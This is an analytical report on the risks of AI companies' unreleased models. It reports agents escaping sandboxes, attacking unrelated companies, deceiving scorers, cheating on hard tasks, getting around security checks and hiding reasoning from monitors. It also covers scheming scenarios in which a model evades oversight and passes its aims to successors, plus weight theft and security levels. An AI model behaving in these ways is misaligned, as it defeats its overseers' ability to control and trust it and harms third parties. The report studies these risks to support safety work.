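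Running more agents increases the danger. If a hypothetical company launched 20,000 agents, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would get out is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Cutting each agent's chance by a factor of 100 would reduce that to about 2%. The real agents weren't independent, because one agent could pass its discovery to hundreds of others. A behaviour too rare to show up in a small trial can therefore cause a large incident in a full test.

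A reduction of that size may be realistic. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents on ExploitGym tasks attacked systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99% when the agents ran with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The company ran these checks itself and already knew what had gone wrong, so the figures may be too optimistic for an unfamiliar failure.

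Even so, the results suggest that OpenAI removed more protection than the measurement required. It had to remove the classifiers, because they block hacking and the tasks consist of hacking. But ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether an agent can use one particular flaw in one particular program. A reviewer that blocks attacks on everything else may sometimes block a legitimate step, but it shouldn't much lower the score of an agent that doesn't cheat.

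### Faulty set-ups and model behaviour

Most of these incidents required both a mistake by the developer and a model that exploited it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran a test with impossible tasks, and its sandboxes shared a service through which agents could communicate. Staff also let a run continue after an alert. These faults would have been harmless with a perfectly obedient model. The agents then ignored an explicit limit on their task, tried to deceive the scorer and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and faults in the sandbox do not explain that behaviour.

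In the incident of 20 September, too, OpenAI was at fault for the gap in the network restrictions and for a search tool that returned unrelated results, but the model decided to look for a way around the restrictions. ROME's unrequested mining was clearly model behaviour, while its outside connection also required a network that allowed it.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. This is fair for the scale of the attack but less persuasive for the underlying behaviour, because the agents in the May and September training runs had no hacking tasks. They were filling in a spreadsheet, looking for a protein file and searching for a person. In each case, the intended tools failed and the agent tried something it wasn't allowed to do.

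Fixing broken tasks would help, but no developer can count on fixing all of them. OpenAI says the size of its training runs and faults in its infrastructure make it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. A model that responds to broken tasks by attacking its surroundings will therefore keep getting chances to do so. Better sandboxes reduce the harm from such a model but don't make it behave better. Better training should make attempts rarer, but a developer has to run the model again to find out whether it worked.

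### Would a release test have prevented any of this?

A release test would not have prevented any of these training incidents, because they happened before there was a finished model to test. The research model in the Hugging Face attack would not have had one at all, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. That model was also undergoing the kind of test companies use to prepare for release, so a rule requiring more such tests could have made the attack more likely.

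GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception because it was already public. Any tests it passed before release did not prevent it from taking part in the attack once OpenAI ran it without the product's safeguards. A stricter release test might have revealed that it would join other agents in forbidden work. But developers usually respond to a bad result by delaying the product, and a delay alone would not have stopped OpenAI from running the same hacking test inside the company.

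OpenAI now has an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. If it had run a similar test on both models before ExploitGym, with fewer agents and no shared services, it might have seen the problem in time. Even this test would have required running the models with reduced safeguards, so the sandbox would still have had to contain them.

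## What can go wrong when a company uses a model it has not released?

During training and testing, a company tries to keep its model inside a sandbox. But to have the model repair its code or run its experiments internally, the company has to give it access to them, often before anyone outside the company has examined the model.

### What the model can reach

Stix and colleagues sort a model's access into permission to read, to write and to execute. A model with all three can write code and add it to the shared codebase without waiting for a person. In 2025 the researchers had no public evidence of which permissions internal models held, but they expected future models to have several at once.

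Such work has grown since then. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. Within six months, the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes into writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold. Agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who starts them (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026), so a scientist's agent may be able to do most of what the scientist can, without stopping to ask. Anthropic and OpenAI protect model weights better, and require two people to approve access to them.

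Companies also have less reason to restrict a model their own staff use than one they release. An unsafe product loses them customers and damages their reputation, while safeguards often make a model less useful. Stix and colleagues add that some companies may let staff train their own variants of a model, which are then hard to track.

A model that a company never releases does not go through the outside testing and public scrutiny that come with a launch, so few people have a chance to notice its faults. Its users may discover a weakness only when something fails, and by then they may depend on the model for their work.

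### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues propose a scheme for sorting these risks, in which the threat comes either from the model acting on its own initiative or from an insider. An insider is an employee or contractor with special access, who may be working with a foreign government or criminals. Either one needs the means to do harm covertly, a motive, and an opportunity left by gaps in the company's controls. The harm takes one of three forms: sabotage of the company's AI research, direct use of the model for something catastrophic such as a large cyberattack, or an unauthorised copy of the weights. The scheme leaves out honest mistakes, such as bad code from a model given a task too hard for it, and theft by outsiders with no inside help.

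Suppose a company asks an unreleased model to compare two ways of making its next model more honest. The model writes the code, runs the experiment and reports that the first method works. Neither method works, but the company uses the first one to train its next model.

For this to be sabotage, the model must have the means, a motive and the opportunity. The means is the skill to distort the experiment in a way that a competent reviewer would miss. The motive needn't be hostile. If training rewarded the model for experiments that appeared to succeed, it may simply be inclined to produce a clear winner. The model has very little opportunity if a second team always repeats important experiments from scratch.

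An insider could use an unreleased model to sabotage the company. An engineer who wanted a competitor to win might lack the skill to hide a harmful change, while the model might have the skill but not attempt sabotage on its own. With access to a helpful-only version, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, the engineer could tell the model to hide the change. A company that checks for insider threats and model threats separately could therefore miss the danger of the two combined.

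All three conditions have to hold, so the danger is less likely than any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 50% chance of having the means, a 10% chance of having a motive and a 20% chance of getting an opportunity. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be 1%. But a more capable model has both greater means and more opportunities, because it is better at finding gaps in the controls and because the company trusts it with more. If the means become certain and the chance of an opportunity doubles to 40%, while the chance of a motive stays at 10%, the overall chance rises to 4%.

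Delaney and colleagues expect safety arguments based on a lack of means to fail first. Arguments based on a lack of opportunity last longer, provided that the company keeps testing its controls by attacking them. In the long run, they think most arguments will depend on a lack of motive, which is the hardest to measure because models sometimes behave well in tests while pursuing other goals. A company can't easily rely on insiders lacking means, opportunity or motive either. Anthropic conceded in its February 2026 risk report that defending against sophisticated insiders required more security than it had achieved.

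They ask companies to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what public AI systems already pose. This comparison works well for risks such as virology advice, where an employee could get much the same help from a public model. It is less useful for sabotage. A public model used by a customer can't reach the company's training systems, so nearly all of the sabotage risk from internal use counts as added risk.

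### What METR found inside four companies

METR used the same three conditions in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company which confidential information could be made public. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto. The assessment covers whole companies over the four weeks to 16 March, so METR can repeat it whether or not anyone is about to release a model.

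To assess what AI agents were able to do, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies told it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one exercise, Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling good plans for subverting the company's monitoring from bad ones. 80,000 Hours gives a more ordinary example of the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four attempts when given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible.

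To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach was how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or taking resources it wasn't meant to have. Deceptiveness included lying to users and erasing evidence. METR found that agents faced with hard tasks "routinely" did such things to finish the task or appear to finish it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

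The collection can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because it contains only what someone noticed and chose to report. It is more informative about what the agents were trying to do. In one case, an agent ran out of credits for the AI model it was supposed to use, so it found and used a free one online. This was a small theft of resources to help with an assigned task. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

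METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model and could get past some of the monitoring with modest effort. He still thought the company would catch a model that was actually hostile within days or, at most, weeks, because doing serious damage takes many actions.

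METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months.

METR's reassurance holds only for a company that actively investigates at the first signs of trouble. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack weren't good at hiding, but they continued for days because nobody at OpenAI was looking hard enough. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

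METR is open about how much the companies' goodwill shaped the exercise. Any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. They could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the result, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These limits don't make the main judgement wrong, but readers can't tell which of the four companies is the least safe.

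### The model that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the most detailed account by a company of faults in its own use of an unreleased model. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed.

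In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's internal chat system, but the contest rules called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a way out and found one, where earlier models would have given up.

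OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Nobody was hurt, and the contest gained a good idea. But OpenAI had lost control of its unpublished research and couldn't get it back, and it couldn't have recovered something more dangerous either.

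In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it got around the check and reported this openly to the user and in its chain of thought. On METR's two scales, this behavior was high in overreach and low in deceptiveness. That combination is the easier one to deal with because a person or program reading along would have noticed the behavior.

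OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it. Earlier controls had mostly checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI then reran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. As of 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion.

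The rerun is weak evidence, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same incidents it had used to design them. Whether the missed cases were "minor" is also debatable. In one of them, the model tried without good reason to log into other employees' machines. It failed, so the consequences were small, but the safeguards were supposed to stop that kind of behaviour. OpenAI published its account on the day its staff traced the Hugging Face break-in to their own agents. The break-in happened during a test that ran without the new protections, so a company can make one use of its models safer while another goes badly wrong.

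An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress. That is fair, since no law required OpenAI to do it. But OpenAI was slow to tell the people outside the company who had been exposed to the risk.

### Could a model shape its successors?

The incidents so far are much milder than the outcomes that critics of internal use fear most. Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apollo Research, describe two of these outcomes, which they label hypothetical. The first depends on scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers don't share.

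In one scenario, a company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training by two thirds, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. Ethics reviews, legal limits and people who want to change its instructions then slow its research, and it starts to work around them quietly. When this succeeds, training reinforces it. Over time, the model makes a habit of acquiring resources and avoiding oversight, and eventually it pursues both for their own sake. By then it is also helping to build the next models, and it can hide copies of itself, weaken research that might expose it, or pass its aims on to those models. By the time the company notices, it may no longer be able to remove the model.

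Rapid progress makes this worse, because the company replaces each model before anyone has examined it properly. In an illustrative calculation, Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms currently reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that AI systems doing research raise this to a factor of 9. The time *t* needed for a year's worth of the old progress then satisfies 9^*t* = 3, so *t* is half a year. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but on the usual exponential scale the rate only doubles, because 9 is 3 squared. Tripling it would require a factor of 27 a year and shorten the time to four months. Both results depend on an assumption about how much AI systems speed up research, so the calculation shows how progress could accelerate but gives no evidence that it will.

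| Step in the scenario | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models do much of the work on their successors | Good for code, where the companies publish their own figures |
| Models break rules to complete a task, and sometimes hide it | Good, from METR's incidents and OpenAI's withdrawn model |
| Training reinforces the rule-breaking | Good in some of OpenAI's training runs |
| Models come to want power in its own right | None that METR knew of outside artificial scenarios |
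| A model deliberately passes its aims to a successor | Conjecture, with one unclear report |
| The company can no longer remove the model | Conjecture, and METR judged it beyond the agents of early 2026 |

In an unclear report based on three unnamed sources, Reuters wrote that an agent at OpenAI had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a post discussing the story, asks for more details and warns against reading too much into it. In training, OpenAI's agents also left notes for one another when they lacked a file, so this agent might have been doing the same to help whichever agent came next. If the notes really were meant for later models, which the report does not establish, they would be the first real sign of the step on which the scenario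 most depends.

A model could also damage its successors without scheming to. Transformer compares skewed research by a model to the tobacco industry's decades of misleading studies, and notes that a model might produce it merely by trying too hard to satisfy its instructions. Some form of this is fairly likely, because models routinely cheat on hard tasks and do a large share of the research. It is harder to say how much it would matter. Cheating to get a good score would probably corrupt experiments in inconsistent directions, and some of the errors would show up when the next model performed worse than expected. A scheming model would skew results in one direction and avoid leaving such clues.

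### Could a few people gain power in secret?

In the second scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to the company's next model for their own ends. The model need not be misaligned. Abusing power in a company usually takes many helpers, who leave paper trails and can refuse or tell others. A sufficiently capable model would do the helpers' work. Stix and colleagues think the group might use it to manipulate people or, in the extreme case, to seize control of a government. A few companies could also gain such control without planning to, if governments came to depend on their models for important decisions.

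One argument is that outsiders might not notice a large advance in a company's unreleased models. Until now, such advances have required new data centres and chips, which are hard to hide. If models improved themselves mainly through better software, outsiders would lose that warning sign.

Restricted access is the best-supported part of this, since few OpenAI staff could use the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. There is also a modest precedent for someone making a model serve its owner's interests. Stix and colleagues cite reports that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at one point instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm these reports. Grok 3 was a public product with many users who could notice strange answers, a check that an internal model used by five people would lack.

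The rest is conjecture, since no public evidence suggests that anyone has used a secret model to gain political power, and abruptly seizing a state would take abilities far beyond writing code. The claim about secrecy also seems too strong for now. Automated research still needs a lot of computing power for experiments, as Delaney and colleagues point out. METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic from the scores of unreleased models, although only because Anthropic let it. The companies' employees also talk to outsiders.

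### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who spoke to Axios in November 2026. The models were far ahead of the public ones, and sources said they had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

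An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic also said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Axios reported, neither company denied that the models are hard to control.

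This is testimony, and nobody outside the companies can check most of it. The sources are unnamed and make up a small fraction of the companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason than others to call a reporter. But the sources have seen the models, and many presumably own shares that would lose value if investors took their warnings seriously. Their general claim also fits what the companies have published about incidents in 2026.

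Their most specific technical claim is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. This seems to conflict with METR's finding in the spring that monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work, partly because the models were built in a way that kept them from carrying out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Both claims can be true, because a model may need to write out its work on a very hard problem and still mislead about something that takes little thought. The internal models are also several months newer than those METR examined. Training can accidentally make the problem worse. Delaney and colleagues mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic mistakenly used its models' chains of thought in training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic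 was uncertain how much this had affected Claude Mythos Preview.

### What companies gain from internal use

Some of Axios' sources see internal use as part of the solution. A company would keep its most capable models inside and offer the public narrower products for business, science or mathematics, so customers could not directly misuse the full model. But both scenarios above would become more likely, because the strongest models would stay permanently out of public view. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers also warn of risks from internal testing and use.

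Using unreleased models internally also has benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Internal use also helps with safety. Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for keeping Voice Engine, which it finished in late 2022, inside the company for over a year while it studied the risks and worked on safeguards. Google DeepMind expects that AI will eventually have to do most of the intellectual work of safety research for that research to keep up with the models.

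OpenAI makes the strongest practical case for using a model internally before releasing it. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do in real work, and the model it withdrew supports this. If OpenAI had released that model straight after evaluations, customers would have discovered its faults, with far more copies running and less monitoring.

But this argument only supports internal use with few users, close monitoring and a willingness to stop. OpenAI learned what it needed from a limited group. Most of the commercial gain, however, comes from letting thousands of agents with wide permissions work faster than anyone can review. Large-scale safety research may also need a great deal of AI labour, but it is where a subtle, self-serving error would do the most harm. A company could reasonably let many agents write safety experiments, as long as people or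 a well-tested older model repeated the ones on which the next model depends.

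## What if a model is stolen before it is released?

A company can switch off a model on its own computers but not a stolen copy. A thief needs only one of the many checkpoints the company stores.

### What a thief gains

A model's weights are the product of everything a company spent on data, computing power and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model is far cheaper, and RAND cites an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), or about 750 words. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for almost 12 trillion words. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which determines how the weights are combined in calculations, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

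A stolen copy comes without most of the developer's protections, because the filters, the logs and the power to ban users are part of the company's service. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it could ban and report the accounts because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. A stolen model would still be trained to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove that with more training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on models whose developers publish the weights are "effectively meaningless". The same is true of safeguards on a stolen model.

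The value of a checkpoint depends on when the company saved it. One from the middle of pre-training is less capable than the finished model and hasn't learned to refuse requests. A criminal who wants a working tool would prefer a late checkpoint, but a government or rival company with its own data centres could take an early one and finish the training itself. Either could also use the stolen model to automate its own AI research, as Delaney and colleagues warn, so one theft could help it build several later models.

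### Weights, methods and access

A rival might steal the methods behind a model instead of its weights. The methods are much harder to contain, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are in code, documents and the memories of its staff, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. But the thief would still have to pay for a training run, which limits who can use the methods and how soon.

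Someone with a stolen login can use a model without having a copy of it. The company still runs the model, so it can read the logs and cut the intruder off. Criminals already use stolen access to released models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they hijack businesses' access and resell it, and that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

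Even temporary access to a model can do lasting harm. An attacker with a few days' access to a strong hacking model might find software flaws that can be used for months. An intruder who collects enough of a model's answers can also use them to train an imitation. According to xAI's policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the company guards against large-scale copying of its models' reasoning because such copying lets others reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power.

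### What outsiders have taken so far

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's unreleased weights up to December 2026.

The closest recent case was at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers but isn't a frontier developer. Hackers broke in twice in October 2026. In the first breach, they reached some partially built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In the second, they reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data, while Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". Fireworks mainly offers open models, so many of these weights may have been variants of models that anyone can download.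 But frontier developers also have development machines and outside suppliers, so a thief could try the same route to an unreleased model.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of weights from models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

Outsiders have also used a restricted model without taking its weights. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners, members of a private online group gained access to it, partly through one member's access as a contractor. They used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) adds that they avoided hacking tasks to reduce the risk of detection.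 The group also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems. But the group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration, so Anthropic had not yet cut off the group's access to a model the company considered too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic had failed to keep Mythos secret even before that. In March, a badly configured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included draft announcements that described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking. No weights leaked, but potential thieves could learn about the model and its claimed hacking ability at least 11 days before the official announcement.

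The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by sophisticated, persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Do unreleased models face a greater risk?

Delaney and colleagues think that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing a released one, and possibly harder. They say this in a note and give little argument for it, but it is plausible. A released model has to stay reachable over the internet, and some customers run models on their own premises. A company could keep a model in training almost completely isolated, but it loses much of this advantage once thousands of internal agents start using the model.

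A theft would probably do more harm before release, because the stolen model is likely to be better than anything the public has and defenders have had no time to prepare. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in March 2026 would have had its hacking skills before Anthropic's partners could use the model to find flaws in their own software. Stealing a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, would save a thief some trouble, but anyone able to steal the weights could probably remove a model's refusals anyway.

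However, a model may be exposed to theft for much longer after release than before it. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% per month before release and 2% per month afterwards, and the model spends six weeks inside the company and then a year on sale. The chance of theft is then about 1.5% before release and 21.5% afterwards, so a theft before release would have to do about 14 times as much harm for the two periods to be equally dangerous. If the model stayed inside for six months, it would have to do less than four times as much harm. If the company never released the model, all of the risk would come from internal storage and use.

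Unreleased models are probably no easier to steal than released ones, but a company usually has a better model in development than its public one, and a thief who could take either would normally choose the better one. This is a good reason to guard unreleased models at least as well as the company's products.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

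| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
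| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels cover training, research and internal use as well as service to customers. SL4 is meant to withstand the kind of operation that a leading state can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 the handful that it considers most important. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of detailed requirements, but companies still have to build systems that meet them.

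The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, which would be difficult during development, when many researchers need to work with the model. RAND partly addresses this by proposing that more people use the weights through software that prevents copying.

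In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, the speaker estimates that most frontier companies are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced may be starting on SL4. She says companies don't state this publicly. xAI does claim publicly that its security can stop a motivated attacker who isn't a state. That is close to SL3, although the claim doesn't mention insiders. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its more dangerous models had a similar aim and did cover attacks by employees, though the company has admitted falling short against sophisticated insiders. If the speaker's estimate is about right, a leading state that made stealing a company's weights a top priority could probably do it.

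### What a limit on outgoing traffic can do

The size of the weights helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out depends on the speed of the connection:

- At 10 gigabits a second, it takes about 13 minutes.
- At 100 megabits a second, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
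- At 10 megabits a second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

A company can therefore gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the company took three hours to notice and stop a theft, a thief copying at the fastest of these speeds would already have the whole model. At 100 megabits a second the thief would have 13.5% of the weights, and at 10 megabits 1.35%, neither of which is enough for a working model.

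The limit only slows a theft, so it is of little use unless someone is watching for one. It also has to cover the total traffic from every copy of the weights, since a single unprotected checkpoint would defeat it. It can't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, and it barely protects training methods, which can fit in a short message. If the weights were compressed to half a byte per parameter, all the times above would halve.

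A very low limit on outgoing data is impractical because it would interfere with ordinary work. If 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic has run at once, each wrote 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, they would produce 6 megabytes a second. A limit below that would slow the agents down, but a limit at that rate would let a thief copy out a terabyte in less than two days. During training, before staff start using the model, the company could set the limit far lower.

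This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Microsoft expects that its most dangerous future models will probably need physical limits on connections between their weights and the outside world.

### When the protection starts

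By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, and METR found measures to protect weights in eleven of them. The main policies mostly base their requirements for stronger security on what a model can do, so these requirements can apply well before release.

| Company | When stronger security starts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | During development, once a model reaches the "High" threshold, or once it reaches or is likely to reach "Critical" |
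| Anthropic | When a model's abilities require the company's ASL-3 security standard |
| Google DeepMind | When a model reaches a "critical capability level", with a recommended security level for each |
| Microsoft | When early indicators call for a closer assessment, with more protection if the model then scores as high-risk |
| Amazon | When the company determines that a model has crossed a critical threshold |
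| Meta | When the company rates a model's risk as high or critical; at moderate risk, security depends on the release plan |

None of the security rules that METR quotes from these companies takes effect when internal use begins. Some of the rules have since changed, and Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026.

A rule based on ability makes more sense than one based on release, since a thief can use a model whether or not it has been released. But to apply such a rule, the company has to know what the model can do. If it tests every eight weeks and a model crosses a threshold one week after a test, the checkpoints could have too little protection for the next seven weeks. OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models reduces this problem by including forecasts. Basic protection from the start also helps. Amazon encrypts intermediate checkpoints when it trains models on its own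 cloud service, and Cohere, a smaller developer, restricts staff access to unreleased weights especially tightly.

The required level can also be too low. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for models that substantially help with severe cyberattacks. By RAND's definition, SL2 isn't meant to stop a criminal syndicate, which is one of the groups most likely to want such a model. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, but says that the whole field must adopt it. This condition makes the protection of the most valuable models depend on an agreement among competitors, though it is understandable, because a company that adopted SL4 alone would bear the burden while its rivals moved faster.

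Better security also takes time to build. RAND warns that some SL5 measures, such as redesigning data centres, may take years. If a company starts on them only when a test shows that a model needs them, the model could be stored for years without their protection.

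## How can a model be tested while it is still being trained?

A company that strengthens its security when a model reaches a certain level of ability has to measure that ability during training. Engineers save checkpoints throughout a run, and testers can copy one to other machines and study it while training continues. The testers need a secure sandbox because a test can itself cause harm.

### From checkpoint to result

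The company first has to choose which checkpoints to test. It can choose them by date, by the amount of computation used so far, or by the stage of training. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies, also mentions changes in who can use the model and what the model can access. Testing after such changes is sensible because giving a harmless checkpoint access to a command line may make it dangerous.

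Testers then prepare the checkpoint, usually with some extra training and a set of tools, and run automated tests that take few resources to run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), each of these tests has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. Meta and Microsoft also begin with simpler tests and follow up only on models that do well in them.

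Screening partly addresses the objection that early tests would use up the people and computers needed for release tests. If a full set of tests took 20 times as much staff and computer time as a screening (an invented figure), fully testing eight checkpoints would take as much as 160 screenings. Screening all eight and fully testing two would take as much as 48.

The saving is worthwhile only if the screening rarely misses a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's framework, the group may recommend no further action when no automated test reaches its threshold, so a poor test could let a dangerous model avoid further scrutiny. Setting the thresholds low is therefore better, even if it causes some false alarms. OpenAI also plans occasional deep dives to check that the automated tests are working.

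Experts can also test a model before its training is finished. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers snapshots from different stages of training over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview also used a snapshot. A result from a snapshot applies to the final model only if the remaining training adds little to the ability being tested.

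### Why a raw checkpoint can look weak

A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training has only learned to continue text. If a tester asks it to find a flaw in a program, it may respond with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper, even if it could find the flaw. It has had no practice with tools. It also hasn't reached the end of pre-training, when developers tend to adjust the weights in smaller steps, which usually improves the model.

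Testers can correct for much of this by giving the checkpoint a short version of the later training. Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least basic fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) so that the model would follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. Anthropic's first policy (2023) counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the dangerous level with extra work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. For GPT-4, using the $78 million training cost that RAND cites, the limit would be $780,000. This limit is reasonable for a criminal group, but a government that stole the weights could spend far more.

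OpenAI has become less strict about fine-tuning models for testing. In its original framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test versions of a model fine-tuned for each type of misuse. Under the 2025 version, whether it tests fine-tuned versions depends on the access that users will get, with published weights as the example. That is fine for a product that customers can't retrain, but the 2023 rule was better for assessing the risk from theft, because someone who steals an unreleased checkpoint can retrain it. METR gives theft as a reason for including fine-tuning in tests.

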